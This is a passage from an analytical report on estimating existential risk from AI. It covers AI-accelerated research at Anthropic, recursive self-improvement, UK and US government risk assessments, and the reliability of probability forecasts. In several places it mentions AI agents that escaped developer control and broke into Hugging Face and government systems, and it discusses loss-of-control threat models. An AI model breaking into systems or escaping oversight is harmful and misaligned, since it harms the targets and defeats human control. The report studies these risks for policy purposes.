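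Five days later Anthropic told investors it had met its threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that the company based this on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed from current ones. The day before, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible, but they mean the declaration is partly a forecast.

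| When in 2026 | Who made the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic, in public | Less than 2 times |
| September | Anthropic, Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 times |
| Autumn | Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 times |
| 5 November | METR | About 2 times (range 1.3 to 3) |

A doubling at one company need not mean that the field is moving twice as fast. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from other companies. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. The figure that includes other companies is probably more relevant to existential risk, because the danger depends mainly on how capable the best systems are, whoever builds them.

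The cause of the acceleration is also uncertain. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI. If the pace has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, then without AI, Anthropic would now be moving at about 1.2 times its earlier pace. But the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

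Outsiders cannot settle this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the decision in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the removal made METR's work harder to check, but thought the details could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. His concern is sensible, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in secrecy. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models.

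Staff opinions are a poor substitute for the missing evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because employees put little effort into their answers, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

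Even if the employees were right about how much faster they work, the company would not be moving 12 times as fast. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments to run, making the other half 12 times faster would make the whole project only about 1.8 times as fast.

### Does the speedup feed on itself?

Recursive self-improvement requires each improvement to speed up research by more than the next improvement grows harder. Suppose the first model takes 12 months to build, and each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the one before it did. If each model also takes twice as much work as the last, the next two take 16 and about 21 months, so progress slows even though research is faster. If each takes only 1.2 times as much work, the next two take about 10 and 8 months, and progress accelerates.

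Anthropic's past year looks more like the second case. METR also saw no evidence of major bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data that would halt progress in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that finding, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. It warned that Anthropic's capability index may exaggerate the speedup, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The speedup estimate could also prove too low for future progress if automating more kinds of research accelerates it further.

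The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Informed people had therefore underestimated AI progress again, as both groups in the 2022 tournament did. But the extrapolation assumes that AI will help with choosing research questions and finding original ideas as it does with well-defined tasks, and there is much less evidence for that.

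METR compared AI agents with people on an open-ended research problem, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, the volunteers have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. METR estimated that each 1% gain had taken roughly 16 hours of human work, worth about $2,500. It then let six AI models try to beat a record from March 2026, with a budget of up to $10,000 for each run.

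The best two agents, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Careful checking showed that GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had made no real progress. METR calculated that the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve equal gains was at most $3,300. Agents were better value than people only below that budget. The speedrun's maintainer thought he could use about 70% of the agents' ideas in principle, but found many of them unoriginal.

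The record was already so well optimised that anyone would have struggled to improve it, and stronger models have come out since. Even so, the result fits METR's finding that researchers at Anthropic use AI mainly as an assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that AI could not yet build its own successor but "may be capable of it in the near future".

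### The same forecast, made now

If the committee repeated its three-year forecast in December 2026, it would need different reasons. It could no longer argue that AI cannot carry out long tasks, at least in software, or that an autonomous cyber tool is as far away as it seemed in 2023. It could still point out that people direct AI research, that developers regained control of the agents that escaped, and that killing or permanently subduing humanity would be extremely difficult. METR made a similar judgement in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreeing that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low while finding it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

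The new forecast would also have to cover more technical change. If AI keeps improving at twice its earlier pace, the three years to December 2029 will bring as much benchmark progress as six years would have before. At the rate METR found when it included other companies' models, those three years would bring a little over four years' worth.

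## How do governments assess the risk now?

The British government routinely forecasts disasters such as floods, blackouts and terrorist attacks a few years ahead. It records these forecasts in the National Security Risk Assessment, a classified document on the most serious risks facing the country, and publishes a public version, the National Risk Register. The current edition, *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July 2026 and is intended for people who plan for emergencies, including those in businesses and charities. This practical purpose helps explain why existential risk from AI fits badly into the register.

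### How the National Risk Register works

The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register* includes risks that would have a substantial impact on the UK's safety, security or critical systems at a national level. The 2025 edition covered 89 risks under nine themes, according to BCI's *Navigating Risks in 2025* (2025).

For each risk, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which Professional Security describes as the worst plausible form the risk could take. In the 2023 edition, the scenario for a cyber attack on the electricity system was a total failure of the national transmission network. Everyone without a backup generator would lose power at once and without warning, and the disruption would spread to phone and internet networks.

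Officials then score how likely the scenario is and how much harm it would do. The scores depend heavily on which scenario they choose. The Record pointed out that the 2023 register rated the impact of cyber attacks on infrastructure, as a group, "moderate", but that of a transmission network failure "catastrophic".

The likelihood scores are bands, which ran from below 0.2% to above 25% in the 2023 edition, according to ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security*. Telecoms Tech News (2023) reported that officials that year put the chance of a serious cyber attack on critical infrastructure at 5% to 25%. A band this wide is good enough for deciding which emergencies to prepare for first.

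Each score also has a time horizon, which in the 2023 and 2025 editions was two years for malicious risks, such as terrorism, and five years for other risks, such as accidents and natural hazards. Professional Security contrasted the 2025 edition with the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report*, which looks one, two and ten years ahead and so gives a better idea of how risks may change.

Since January 2025, officials have updated their risk assessments several times a year instead of waiting for a new edition. This partly makes up for the short horizons, because officials can raise a score soon after new evidence appears. Frequent updates do not help with precautions that take more than five years to put in place.

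The 2026 edition of the UK's National Risk Register added seven risks, including interference in the democratic process and several cyber threats, according to Defence Online (2026). The cyber scenarios include attacks on digital infrastructure, water supplies and police systems, and some could in theory cause mass casualties, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. The government said AI was making cyber attacks more sophisticated and more common. In these scenarios, then, AI makes an existing danger worse, and a person or state is still responsible for the attack.

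### Why a ten-year existential risk fits badly

If officials accepted that the risk of an existential disaster from AI was 10% over ten years, they would have to convert it to a two-year or five-year risk to put it in the register. The result would depend on how the hazard rate changes over the decade.

| Path of the hazard, for a 10% risk over ten years | First two years | First five years |
|---|---|---|
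| Constant | 2.1% | 5.1% |
| Doubling every year | 0.03% | 0.3% |

If the hazard doubles every year, the two-year figure falls in the register's lowest band. Officials could therefore follow the method correctly and give the lowest score to a risk with a one-in-ten chance of ending humanity within the decade.

They would also have to decide whether a loss of control counts as malicious. The Cabinet Office describes malicious risks as threats from people who want to do harm, and other risks as accidents or natural hazards. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 without anyone at OpenAI wanting them to, which suggests an accident. But the agents chose a target and worked together to break into it, which is much more like an attack. The choice of category could change the score, because on the doubling path the five-year risk is about ten times the two-year risk.

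The register's scales are also too coarse at the ends that matter for existential risk. Its top level of impact starts at about 1,000 deaths and has no upper limit, so a disaster that killed 2,000 people would get the same rating as human extinction. All probabilities below 0.2% share one band. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts' estimate of the chance of extinction by 2030 was 200 times the superforecasters' estimate, but both would fall in that band.

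To write a reasonable worst-case scenario, officials would also have to take a side on whether AI could plausibly cause extinction, which is much of what the experts disagree about. Even if everyone agreed it was plausible, an extinction scenario would be of little use to the register's readers, because a hospital can't make a local plan for the end of humanity the way it can buy generators for a blackout. A smaller loss of control, such as AI agents shutting down a water company for a week, would be much more useful to emergency planners, but they would learn almost nothing from it about existential risk.

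The government separately classes AI as a "chronic" risk, meaning a pressure that builds over a long period rather than a single emergency. This category better fits a gradual handover of decisions to AI systems, which has no obvious date. But officials can describe a chronic risk without estimating when it would become irreversible or how likely that is, so the ten-year probability is still missing.

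### The AI Security Institute's letter

AISI's directors gave a more direct assessment in the four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), dated 29 November 2026. They believed that, unless something changed, the technology's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", and that serious harm might follow. They added that they remained "highly uncertain". The government published the letter on 30 November, and Burnham read its main conclusion to a committee of MPs the same day.

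According to the business magazine Inc. Russia (2026), the directors drew in their letter on three years of AISI research into what leading models can do, how they behave and how well safeguards work. They also used data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent research organisations.

Much of the data concerned AI's part in building AI. Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work on 26% of the company's research tasks in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. AI played a substantial part in more than 90% of the company's research work, though Anthropic had not yet recorded a fully autonomous process for developing new models. At OpenAI, the average researcher directed AI agents that did the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour working days every day, up from about half a working day at the start of the year. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the agents'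 work in September would have cost about twice as much as the researchers' pay, excluding shares.

These figures show a rapid change in how the companies work, but they are a better measure of how much work AI does than of what it achieves. An agent could spend six working days on experiments that a good researcher would have known to skip. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled is a better guide to results, and that increase is far smaller than the twelvefold rise in agent work at OpenAI.

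The directors thought that using AI to develop AI could speed up progress considerably as early as 2027. If it led to full recursive self-improvement, changes that used to take years might take much less time. They thought this prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times.

They also worried about partial automation. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check the work. Any errors those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. This could happen even if no AI has hostile aims or can build its successor alone. Anthropic has already struggled to check new training environments as quickly as it created them.

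Secrecy makes the risk harder for governments to assess. Companies increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some. Officials and independent researchers might therefore not learn what AI can do until long after companies have started relying on it. The directors planned to propose voluntary industry standards within weeks, because developers currently decide for themselves how much danger is acceptable, and outsiders often cannot check whether they follow their own rules.

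The directors also explained why they might be wrong. They described their conclusions as conjecture and did not know when progress would accelerate, or by how much. A shortage of computing power or new training data could slow progress, as could AI's difficulty interpreting ambiguous results without help. Many of the statistics came from the developers' internal estimates.

The passages that Burnham and Reuters quoted are about losing oversight and control. None of them mentions extinction or gives a probability. "Could" leaves the likelihood open, and "highly uncertain" describes only the directors' confidence. A reader could agree with the quoted conclusion whether they put the chance of AI outrunning human control at 5% or 60%. In the letter, the directors said research might accelerate in 2027, which would not mean that a disaster was due that year.

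AISI's directors also wrote in the letter that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. The directors were worried by the lack of evidence that people could control much stronger AI, whereas the Lords committee had been reassured in 2024 by the lack of evidence that AI was close to posing an existential threat. Both kinds of evidence can be missing at once, so the change in tone between 2024 and 2026 comes partly from a different view of what needs proving.

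### How ministers' language changed

British officials had raised the possibility of losing control of AI well before the letter. In 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote to Parliament about AISI's work in *Letter AI Security Institute*. He cited the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* and said the government had to consider that danger could come from AI models themselves as well as from people misusing them. He accepted that nobody yet knew the full extent of these risks.

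In October 2025 Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, spoke of "potential future risks" from autonomous systems that might evade human control. He also said he was a tech optimist and was "not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios", according to the House of Lords Library. In December 2025 Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, wrote that many experts took a possible loss of control seriously and that it warranted "close attention", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In January 2026 a member of the Lords quoted AISI's description of the worst case, a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control", in an exchange published by Westminster Brief. That outcome would be existential under the wider definitions, even if everyone survived.

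Burnham was still fairly measured in September 2026. On the day Hubinger published his ten-year estimate, Liberal Democrat leader Sir Ed Davey asked the prime minister about a report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security but said it could also be "the source of solutions to keeping us safer", according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. He had recently given Narayan a seat at the cabinet table.

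Narayan came closer to giving a probability in a speech on 12 October. An OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website earlier in the year, and he said it seemed "likely, if not inevitable" that Britain's cyber defences would also be breached, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*. On the probability yardstick, "likely" means about 55% to 75%, while "inevitable" means 100%. Narayan gave no date, and almost any country's defences will fail somewhere if the period is long enough. But events could confirm his claim, and the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions came the following month.

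On 30 November Burnham gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, made up of the MPs who chair other parliamentary committees. He said that AI might soon be developed with little or no human work, and could then improve itself in ways people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he called this a "dangerous tipping point" that the world was approaching. According to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), he also told the MPs that "we're at the tipping point" where AI could start to cause significant harm.

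These phrases are stronger than the letter's main conclusion. "Tipping point" suggests a point after which change is hard to reverse, but AISI's directors were highly uncertain and thought several bottlenecks might slow progress. Burnham did read out their uncertainty, and told the MPs that the outlook was not "all doom". Downing Street's claim that AI was advancing "much faster than anyone expected" is harder to defend, since Kokotajlo and Alexander had described very rapid progress in their 2025 scenario.

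Narayan went further on 2 December, when Times Radio asked him whether he agreed with an AI expert who had told the station that the possibility of human extinction kept her up at night. "I'm incredibly worried about it," he replied, according to LBC's *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction*. He then said the "most chronic risk" was that Britain would depend on technology companies elsewhere, as it had after the last wave of technology. He added that the country could reduce the risks in the long term only by building AI at home, shaped by its own values.

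His answer shows that a minister responsible for AI was willing to treat extinction as a serious subject, a marked change from "close attention" a year earlier. It does not indicate how likely he thinks extinction is, since someone can be incredibly worried about a 1% chance of losing everyone they know. His remedy also addresses a different problem, because an AI system built in Britain could escape human control as easily as one built in California.

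### The United States

American law requires more explicit estimates. Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022 as part of an annual defence bill. Under the act, the Department of Homeland Security must assess global catastrophic and existential risks over the next thirty years, with separate estimates of likelihood and consequences. The research organisation RAND published an assessment for the department in 2024, covering AI alongside nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroid and comet impacts. The assessment predates the break-ins of 2026 and most of the recent rise in AI's use in AI research.

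President Donald Trump takes a very different position from Burnham. In September 2026 he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to WSOC-TV. He has also called fears about AI's risks a hoax, according to *AI oversight*, an opinion article in Mint. His administration wants AI companies to regulate themselves, and he rejects a slowdown partly because China could catch up.

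The administration has nevertheless treated some models as dangerous, or at least as too valuable to share. It imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. It also barred Britain from accessing the latest American models, but had lifted the ban by the time of Narayan's October speech. These decisions are hard to reconcile with the view that the risks are a hoax. But they don't show that anyone in the White House fears extinction, since a government could restrict exports to keep hacking tools away from enemies or to keep a commercial lead.

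The United States also has a government centre that tests AI models. It was recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments, according to Transformer, which reported in July that the centre was still testing models. By November the centre had no permanent leader, and the White House had asked its officials to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026). Critics feared that political pressure would change or soften the centre's findings. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring it more influence and money.

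The American government may therefore know more about the risk than it says in public. Outsiders cannot tell whether the centre's unpublished tests support or contradict the president's position. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. Trump has since commissioned a report on AI risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which could show, if he publishes it, whether his scientific advisers share his view.

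### Comparing the assessments

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the closest thing to a shared international assessment, though the independent experts who wrote it do not speak for governments. Bengio and colleagues found that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed for a loss of control, but were improving in relevant areas. They also described wide disagreement among experts about how likely a loss of control was. They published the report in February 2026, several months before the attack on Hugging Face, so their account of current abilities may already be too reassuring. Experts clearly still disagree about the likelihood after the attack.

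The official statements differ in what they cover, and most leave out either the period or the likelihood.

| Source | Date | Event | Period | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Risk Register | 2023 edition | Listed emergencies, such as a cyber attack on infrastructure | Two or five years | Bands from below 0.2% to above 25% |
| Ken McCallum | October 2025 | AI systems evade human control | "Future" | None given |
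| Kanishka Narayan | December 2025 | Loss of control over advanced AI | None given | None given |
| Donald Trump | September 2026 | AI's risks in general | None given | Calls the fears a hoax |
| Kanishka Narayan | October 2026 | A breach of Britain's cyber defences | None given | "Likely, if not inevitable" |
| AISI's directors | November 2026 | AI advances faster than people can control it | None given for the harm | "Could" happen |
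| Andy Burnham | November 2026 | AI improves itself beyond human control | "Approaching" | "Could" happen |
| Kanishka Narayan | December 2026 | Human extinction | None given | None given |

Only the National Risk Register gives both a period and a numerical probability, and it does so for emergencies that mostly resemble past ones. Officials have records of floods, blackouts and cyber attacks, but none of AI systems permanently escaping human control, so any probability given for that would depend on judgement. Publishing a figure would also be politically awkward. If the government announced a 3% chance of extinction within ten years, the public would reasonably ask why it had not done more, and opponents would call the number invented.

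But without numbers, official statements are hard to disprove, and changes in the government's view are hard to measure. In 2023 the Government Office for Science wrote that it could not rule out an existential threat, a claim that almost no evidence could overturn. The same is true of a statement that AI "could" outrun human control. British ministers became more worried between September and December 2026, but nobody outside government can tell whether they had raised their estimate from 1% to 2% or from 1% to 20%, which would justify very different policies.

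Officials could publish a wide probability range and say they have low confidence in it, as British intelligence analysts already do on other subjects. AISI's directors could, for example, give a range for the chance that people lose control of an advanced AI system by the end of 2029, and separately estimate how likely such a loss would be to become permanent. Readers could compare even a range of 1% to 20% with next year's estimate to see whether the directors' view had changed.

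## Are the probabilities reliable enough to guide policy?

A published range would help only if its numbers had some basis. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who expect people to stay in charge of AI, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that the numbers have none. They accept that one-off events can have probabilities and do not object to forecasting AI risk as research, but they do object to governments acting on the forecasts. A state owes people a justification for restricting what they may do, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not think a forecaster's guess provides one.

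### No past cases and no model

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that using a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. People have proposed comparing extinction by AI with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. None of these comparisons shows how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or to lose control of it.

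Estimates of AI risk can vary from near zero to near 100% depending on what AI is compared with. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander notes that none of a hundred or so major inventions has killed humanity, which suggests a risk near zero. He also claims that each more intelligent human species wiped out the one before it, which suggests a risk near 100%. *On Individual Risk* (2014) treats this as a general problem in statistics with no unambiguous solution, though people can often choose a reasonable comparison and defend it. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that the problem is one of degree, but they consider AI an extreme case.

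A good theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, and from the relation between size and frequency they can estimate how often much larger ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Nobody has a comparable theory of the inventions, companies and governments on which the risk from AI depends. Carlsmith calculates that risk by multiplying six probabilities, but each of them is his own judgement.

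### Scoring rare events

People can trust a weather forecaster without following the reasoning, because they can check whether it rains on about 30% of the days when the forecast gives a 30% chance of rain. This kind of check takes a very long time for rare events.

Suppose one forecaster gives each of a set of possible disasters a probability of 1%, another gives each 0.1%, and one of them is right. Each disaster that does not happen favours the 0.1% forecaster by a factor of only 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. A hundred cases without a disaster favour that forecaster by a factor of about 2.5. An observer needs about 630 independent cases to pick the right forecaster at least 95% of the time, whichever one it is. The 1% forecaster expects about six disasters in that many cases and the 0.1% forecaster expects fewer than one, so the observer can side with the 1% forecaster if three or more occur.

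If each case is a ten-year period, the test takes 6,300 years, and nobody will survive to record the result if the disaster is extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor give a harder example, in which two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Telling which forecaster is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes, and about a trillion under the Brier rule, which uses the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome.

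These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so one of them may get easier ones. If both answered the same questions, a rough calculation suggests the number needed would fall to about 100,000 forecasts under either rule, of which about 1,000 would concern events with a probability below 1%. That is still far more than could be collected for existential risk.

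### Intelligence and nuclear safety

Governments often act on probabilities that rest on judgement. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger engineers, who warned of disaster without large statistical trials to draw on. When officials cannot avoid a choice, doing nothing is one of the options, and they have to work with whatever rough estimates experts can give them.

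Events soon settle many of the forecasts that intelligence analysts make every day. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian analysts, which found the analysts systematically underconfident. Between 2011 and 2015, the research arm of the American intelligence community ran forecasting competitions with hundreds of questions on subjects such as naval clashes in the South China Sea, according to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*. An agency can therefore learn how far to trust its analysts on questions of this kind, but it has no such record for forecasts of human extinction.

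Officials' quick judgements are much less reliable. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* also reports surveys of 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Statements that the officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. They were answering a survey, not preparing a real assessment, and two minutes of training improved their results. Still, a minister who is asked about extinction risk in a radio interview is probably relying on the same kind of intuition.

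Nuclear regulators have more experience of turning expert judgement into numbers. In *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process*, Tregoning, Abramson and Scott (2008) describe how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked a panel of experts how often reactor pipes and similar parts would break. The experts broadly agreed about the causes but much less about the frequencies. The group's estimate depended most on how the staff averaged the answers, so Tregoning and colleagues did not recommend one set of figures for every purpose.

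The averaging method would matter even more for AI. If three forecasters give 0.01%, 1% and 20%, their ordinary average is 7%. Their geometric mean, the cube root of their product, is about 0.6%.

The nuclear panel could also use operating records and the physics of how metal cracks, neither of which has an equivalent for AI. Even with these advantages, safety analysts have made large errors. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three to five core damage events in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, or about one every 2,000 to 5,000 reactor-years. It finds that the frequency of nuclear accidents costing more than $1 billion had been underestimated about a hundredfold. *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (Wortman, Kee and Kannan, 2021) argues that calculated risks come out too low partly because the methods cannot account for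 links between the event that starts an accident and the failure of the protections against it. A tsunami, for example, may cut off a plant's power and also flood its backup generators.

These precedents show that a government can reasonably act on uncertain probability estimates, but they do not make the estimates for AI more accurate. The nuclear record is a particular reason to be wary of low estimates.

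### The number behind "negligible"

A government that refuses to use probabilities still has to decide how much to do. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, points out that calling a risk "negligible" is also a forecast, but a vaguer one. Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* observes that "very unlikely" describes both the chance that people will reach Pluto by 2050 and the chance that they will reach the Andromeda galaxy by then, though the second is far harder to imagine.

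Conflicts between beliefs are also easier to notice when the beliefs are stated as numbers rather than as "negligible" or "more worried". The Metaculus reply imagines a sceptic who puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million. The sceptic gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and would raise the estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. These figures conflict, because a 1% chance of facing a one-in-a-thousand risk already amounts to one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's total.

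The reply is convincing about language but less so about policy. A government's decision shows only whether it thinks the risk is above or below some threshold. A minister can reject a ban on new AI models without deciding whether the risk is 0.01% or 2%. A single number can also make an estimate look better supported than it is, which is why intelligence analysts rate their confidence separately.

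### Testing forecasters on nearer events

Forecasters can build a track record on questions that resolve sooner. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus users gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. Their figure was 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on 24 February. One event is weak evidence of forecasting skill, but the rising number was easier to follow than a series of conflicting articles.

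Narayanan and Kapoor accept this kind of forecasting for AI milestones if the questions are clear and matter in the real world. They cite a Metaculus question on which users gave a 96% chance that AI would reach "intelligence parity" with people before 2040. The question defined parity by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, so even a correct answer would not show whether AI could do most jobs.

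Someone who predicts AI progress well may know no more than anyone else about whether an advanced system would turn against people, or whether people could stop it. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk.

The tournament also scored participants on how well they predicted one another's forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* reports that the superforecasters in the most accurate fifth on this measure put the risk of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, while those in the least accurate fifth put it at 7%. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust this method even though its results support their view. Now that the medians are public, a participant in a future tournament could score well by staying close to them, without learning anything about AI.

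### The same standard for low estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that published estimates are probably too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and people worried about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. In a footnote, they set aside reasons the estimates might be too low. They say the burden of proof is on people who want restrictions, because those people cite the high estimates.

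That is a reasonable rule about who must justify a restriction, but it doesn't lower the risk or make a low estimate a reason for doing nothing. The Lords committee's "almost certain" and "highly likely" have the same weaknesses as Evan Hubinger's "above 10%". The committee had no suitable class of past events, no accepted model and no record of how accurately its witnesses had forecast similar questions. If its three-year forecast holds, that will add only one case in which no catastrophe occurred.

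Narayanan and Kapoor also state that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but this claim compares two risks of the kind they say nobody can estimate. A reader who commented on their essay made a similar objection and added that policies should help whether the risk is high or negligible.

Alexander calls the inference from "nobody knows what will happen" to "it will be fine" the "safe uncertainty fallacy". But ignorance doesn't justify a high estimate either. *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* describes disputes in which one person puts the risk at about 10% and another calls that overconfident and prefers 0.5%, and traces them to different views of what happens by default. Someone who thinks AI will go well unless several things go wrong will lower their estimate if they doubt that each of those things will happen, while someone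 who thinks it will go badly unless people solve several hard problems will raise theirs if they doubt the solutions.

Doubt has an especially large effect on very small probabilities. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) points out that a risk estimate holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is therefore:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

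The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by AI by 2030 was one in a million. If there is a 1% chance that their reasoning is flawed, and the risk is 1% if it is, that possibility alone adds a risk of one in 10,000, a hundred times their estimate. An estimate of 10% is much less sensitive to such errors. If there is a 50% chance that the argument for it is flawed, and no risk if it is, the estimate falls only to 5%. A claim of "one in a million" therefore needs far stronger support than a claim of "highly likely not", because the latter leaves plenty of room for error.

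### Deciding without a trusted number

Decision theorists call uncertainty deep when people do not know, or cannot agree on, how likely the outcomes are or which model describes them. Nordström (2021), in *AI under great uncertainty*, adds that governments deciding how to use AI may not know all of their options or the limits of the problem. *On strategies for risk management and decision making under uncertainty* (2023) collects methods that practitioners use when they cannot forecast outcomes, many of which make a system sturdier or quicker to react. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) explains one established approach, robust decision-making, in which planners look for options that hold up in many possible futures instead of the best option for one.

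An official could take a wide range of probabilities, such as 0.01% to 20%, and ask whether the right decision changes anywhere within it. If it doesn't, the official doesn't need a more precise estimate. If the decision changes at 3%, the official needs to know only whether the risk is above or below 3%.

When even a range of probabilities is hard to defend, officials can compare policies across scenarios. The scores below are invented. Regret is how far a policy's score falls below the best score in the same scenario.

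| Policy | People keep control of AI | People lose control of AI | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new measures | 0 | −100 | 80 |
| Better defences and incident reporting | −2 | −60 | 40 |
| Ban on more capable models | −50 | −20 | 50 |

Someone who wants to minimise their largest possible regret would choose better defences, and wouldn't need a probability to do so. But if losing control were a hundred times as bad as these scores suggest, they would choose the ban, however unlikely the loss of control was. Ignoring probability can therefore mean choosing a policy solely because of the worst outcome imaginable.

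Narayanan and Kapoor see a similar danger in multiplying a tiny probability by an almost infinite loss, which they compare to Pascal's wager. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny, but Narayanan and Kapoor dispute those estimates. The problem is hard to avoid without at least a rough idea of how low the probability could be.

Some policies are attractive in almost any scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* lists early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, reporting of harmful incidents and more technical expertise in government. Other policies help in one scenario and hurt in another. Making powerful models widely available could help people defend themselves against ordinary misuse, but it could also make a superintelligent system harder to contain. Limiting such models to a few companies could have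 the opposite effects. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour wide availability while preparing to change course. Agreement on the first group of policies would not settle disputes over the most expensive ones, such as stopping AI development, because the case for stopping depends on how large the risk is.

Many cheaper decisions depend only on whether the risk exceeds some threshold. Suppose an incident-reporting and emergency-shutdown scheme would cost Britain £700 million over ten years and remove one hundredth of the existential risk from AI in that time. Valuing the lives of 70 million people in Britain at £1 million each, and counting nothing else, puts the loss from a disaster that kills everyone at £70 trillion. The scheme's expected benefit is:

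probability of disaster × 1/100 × £70 trillion

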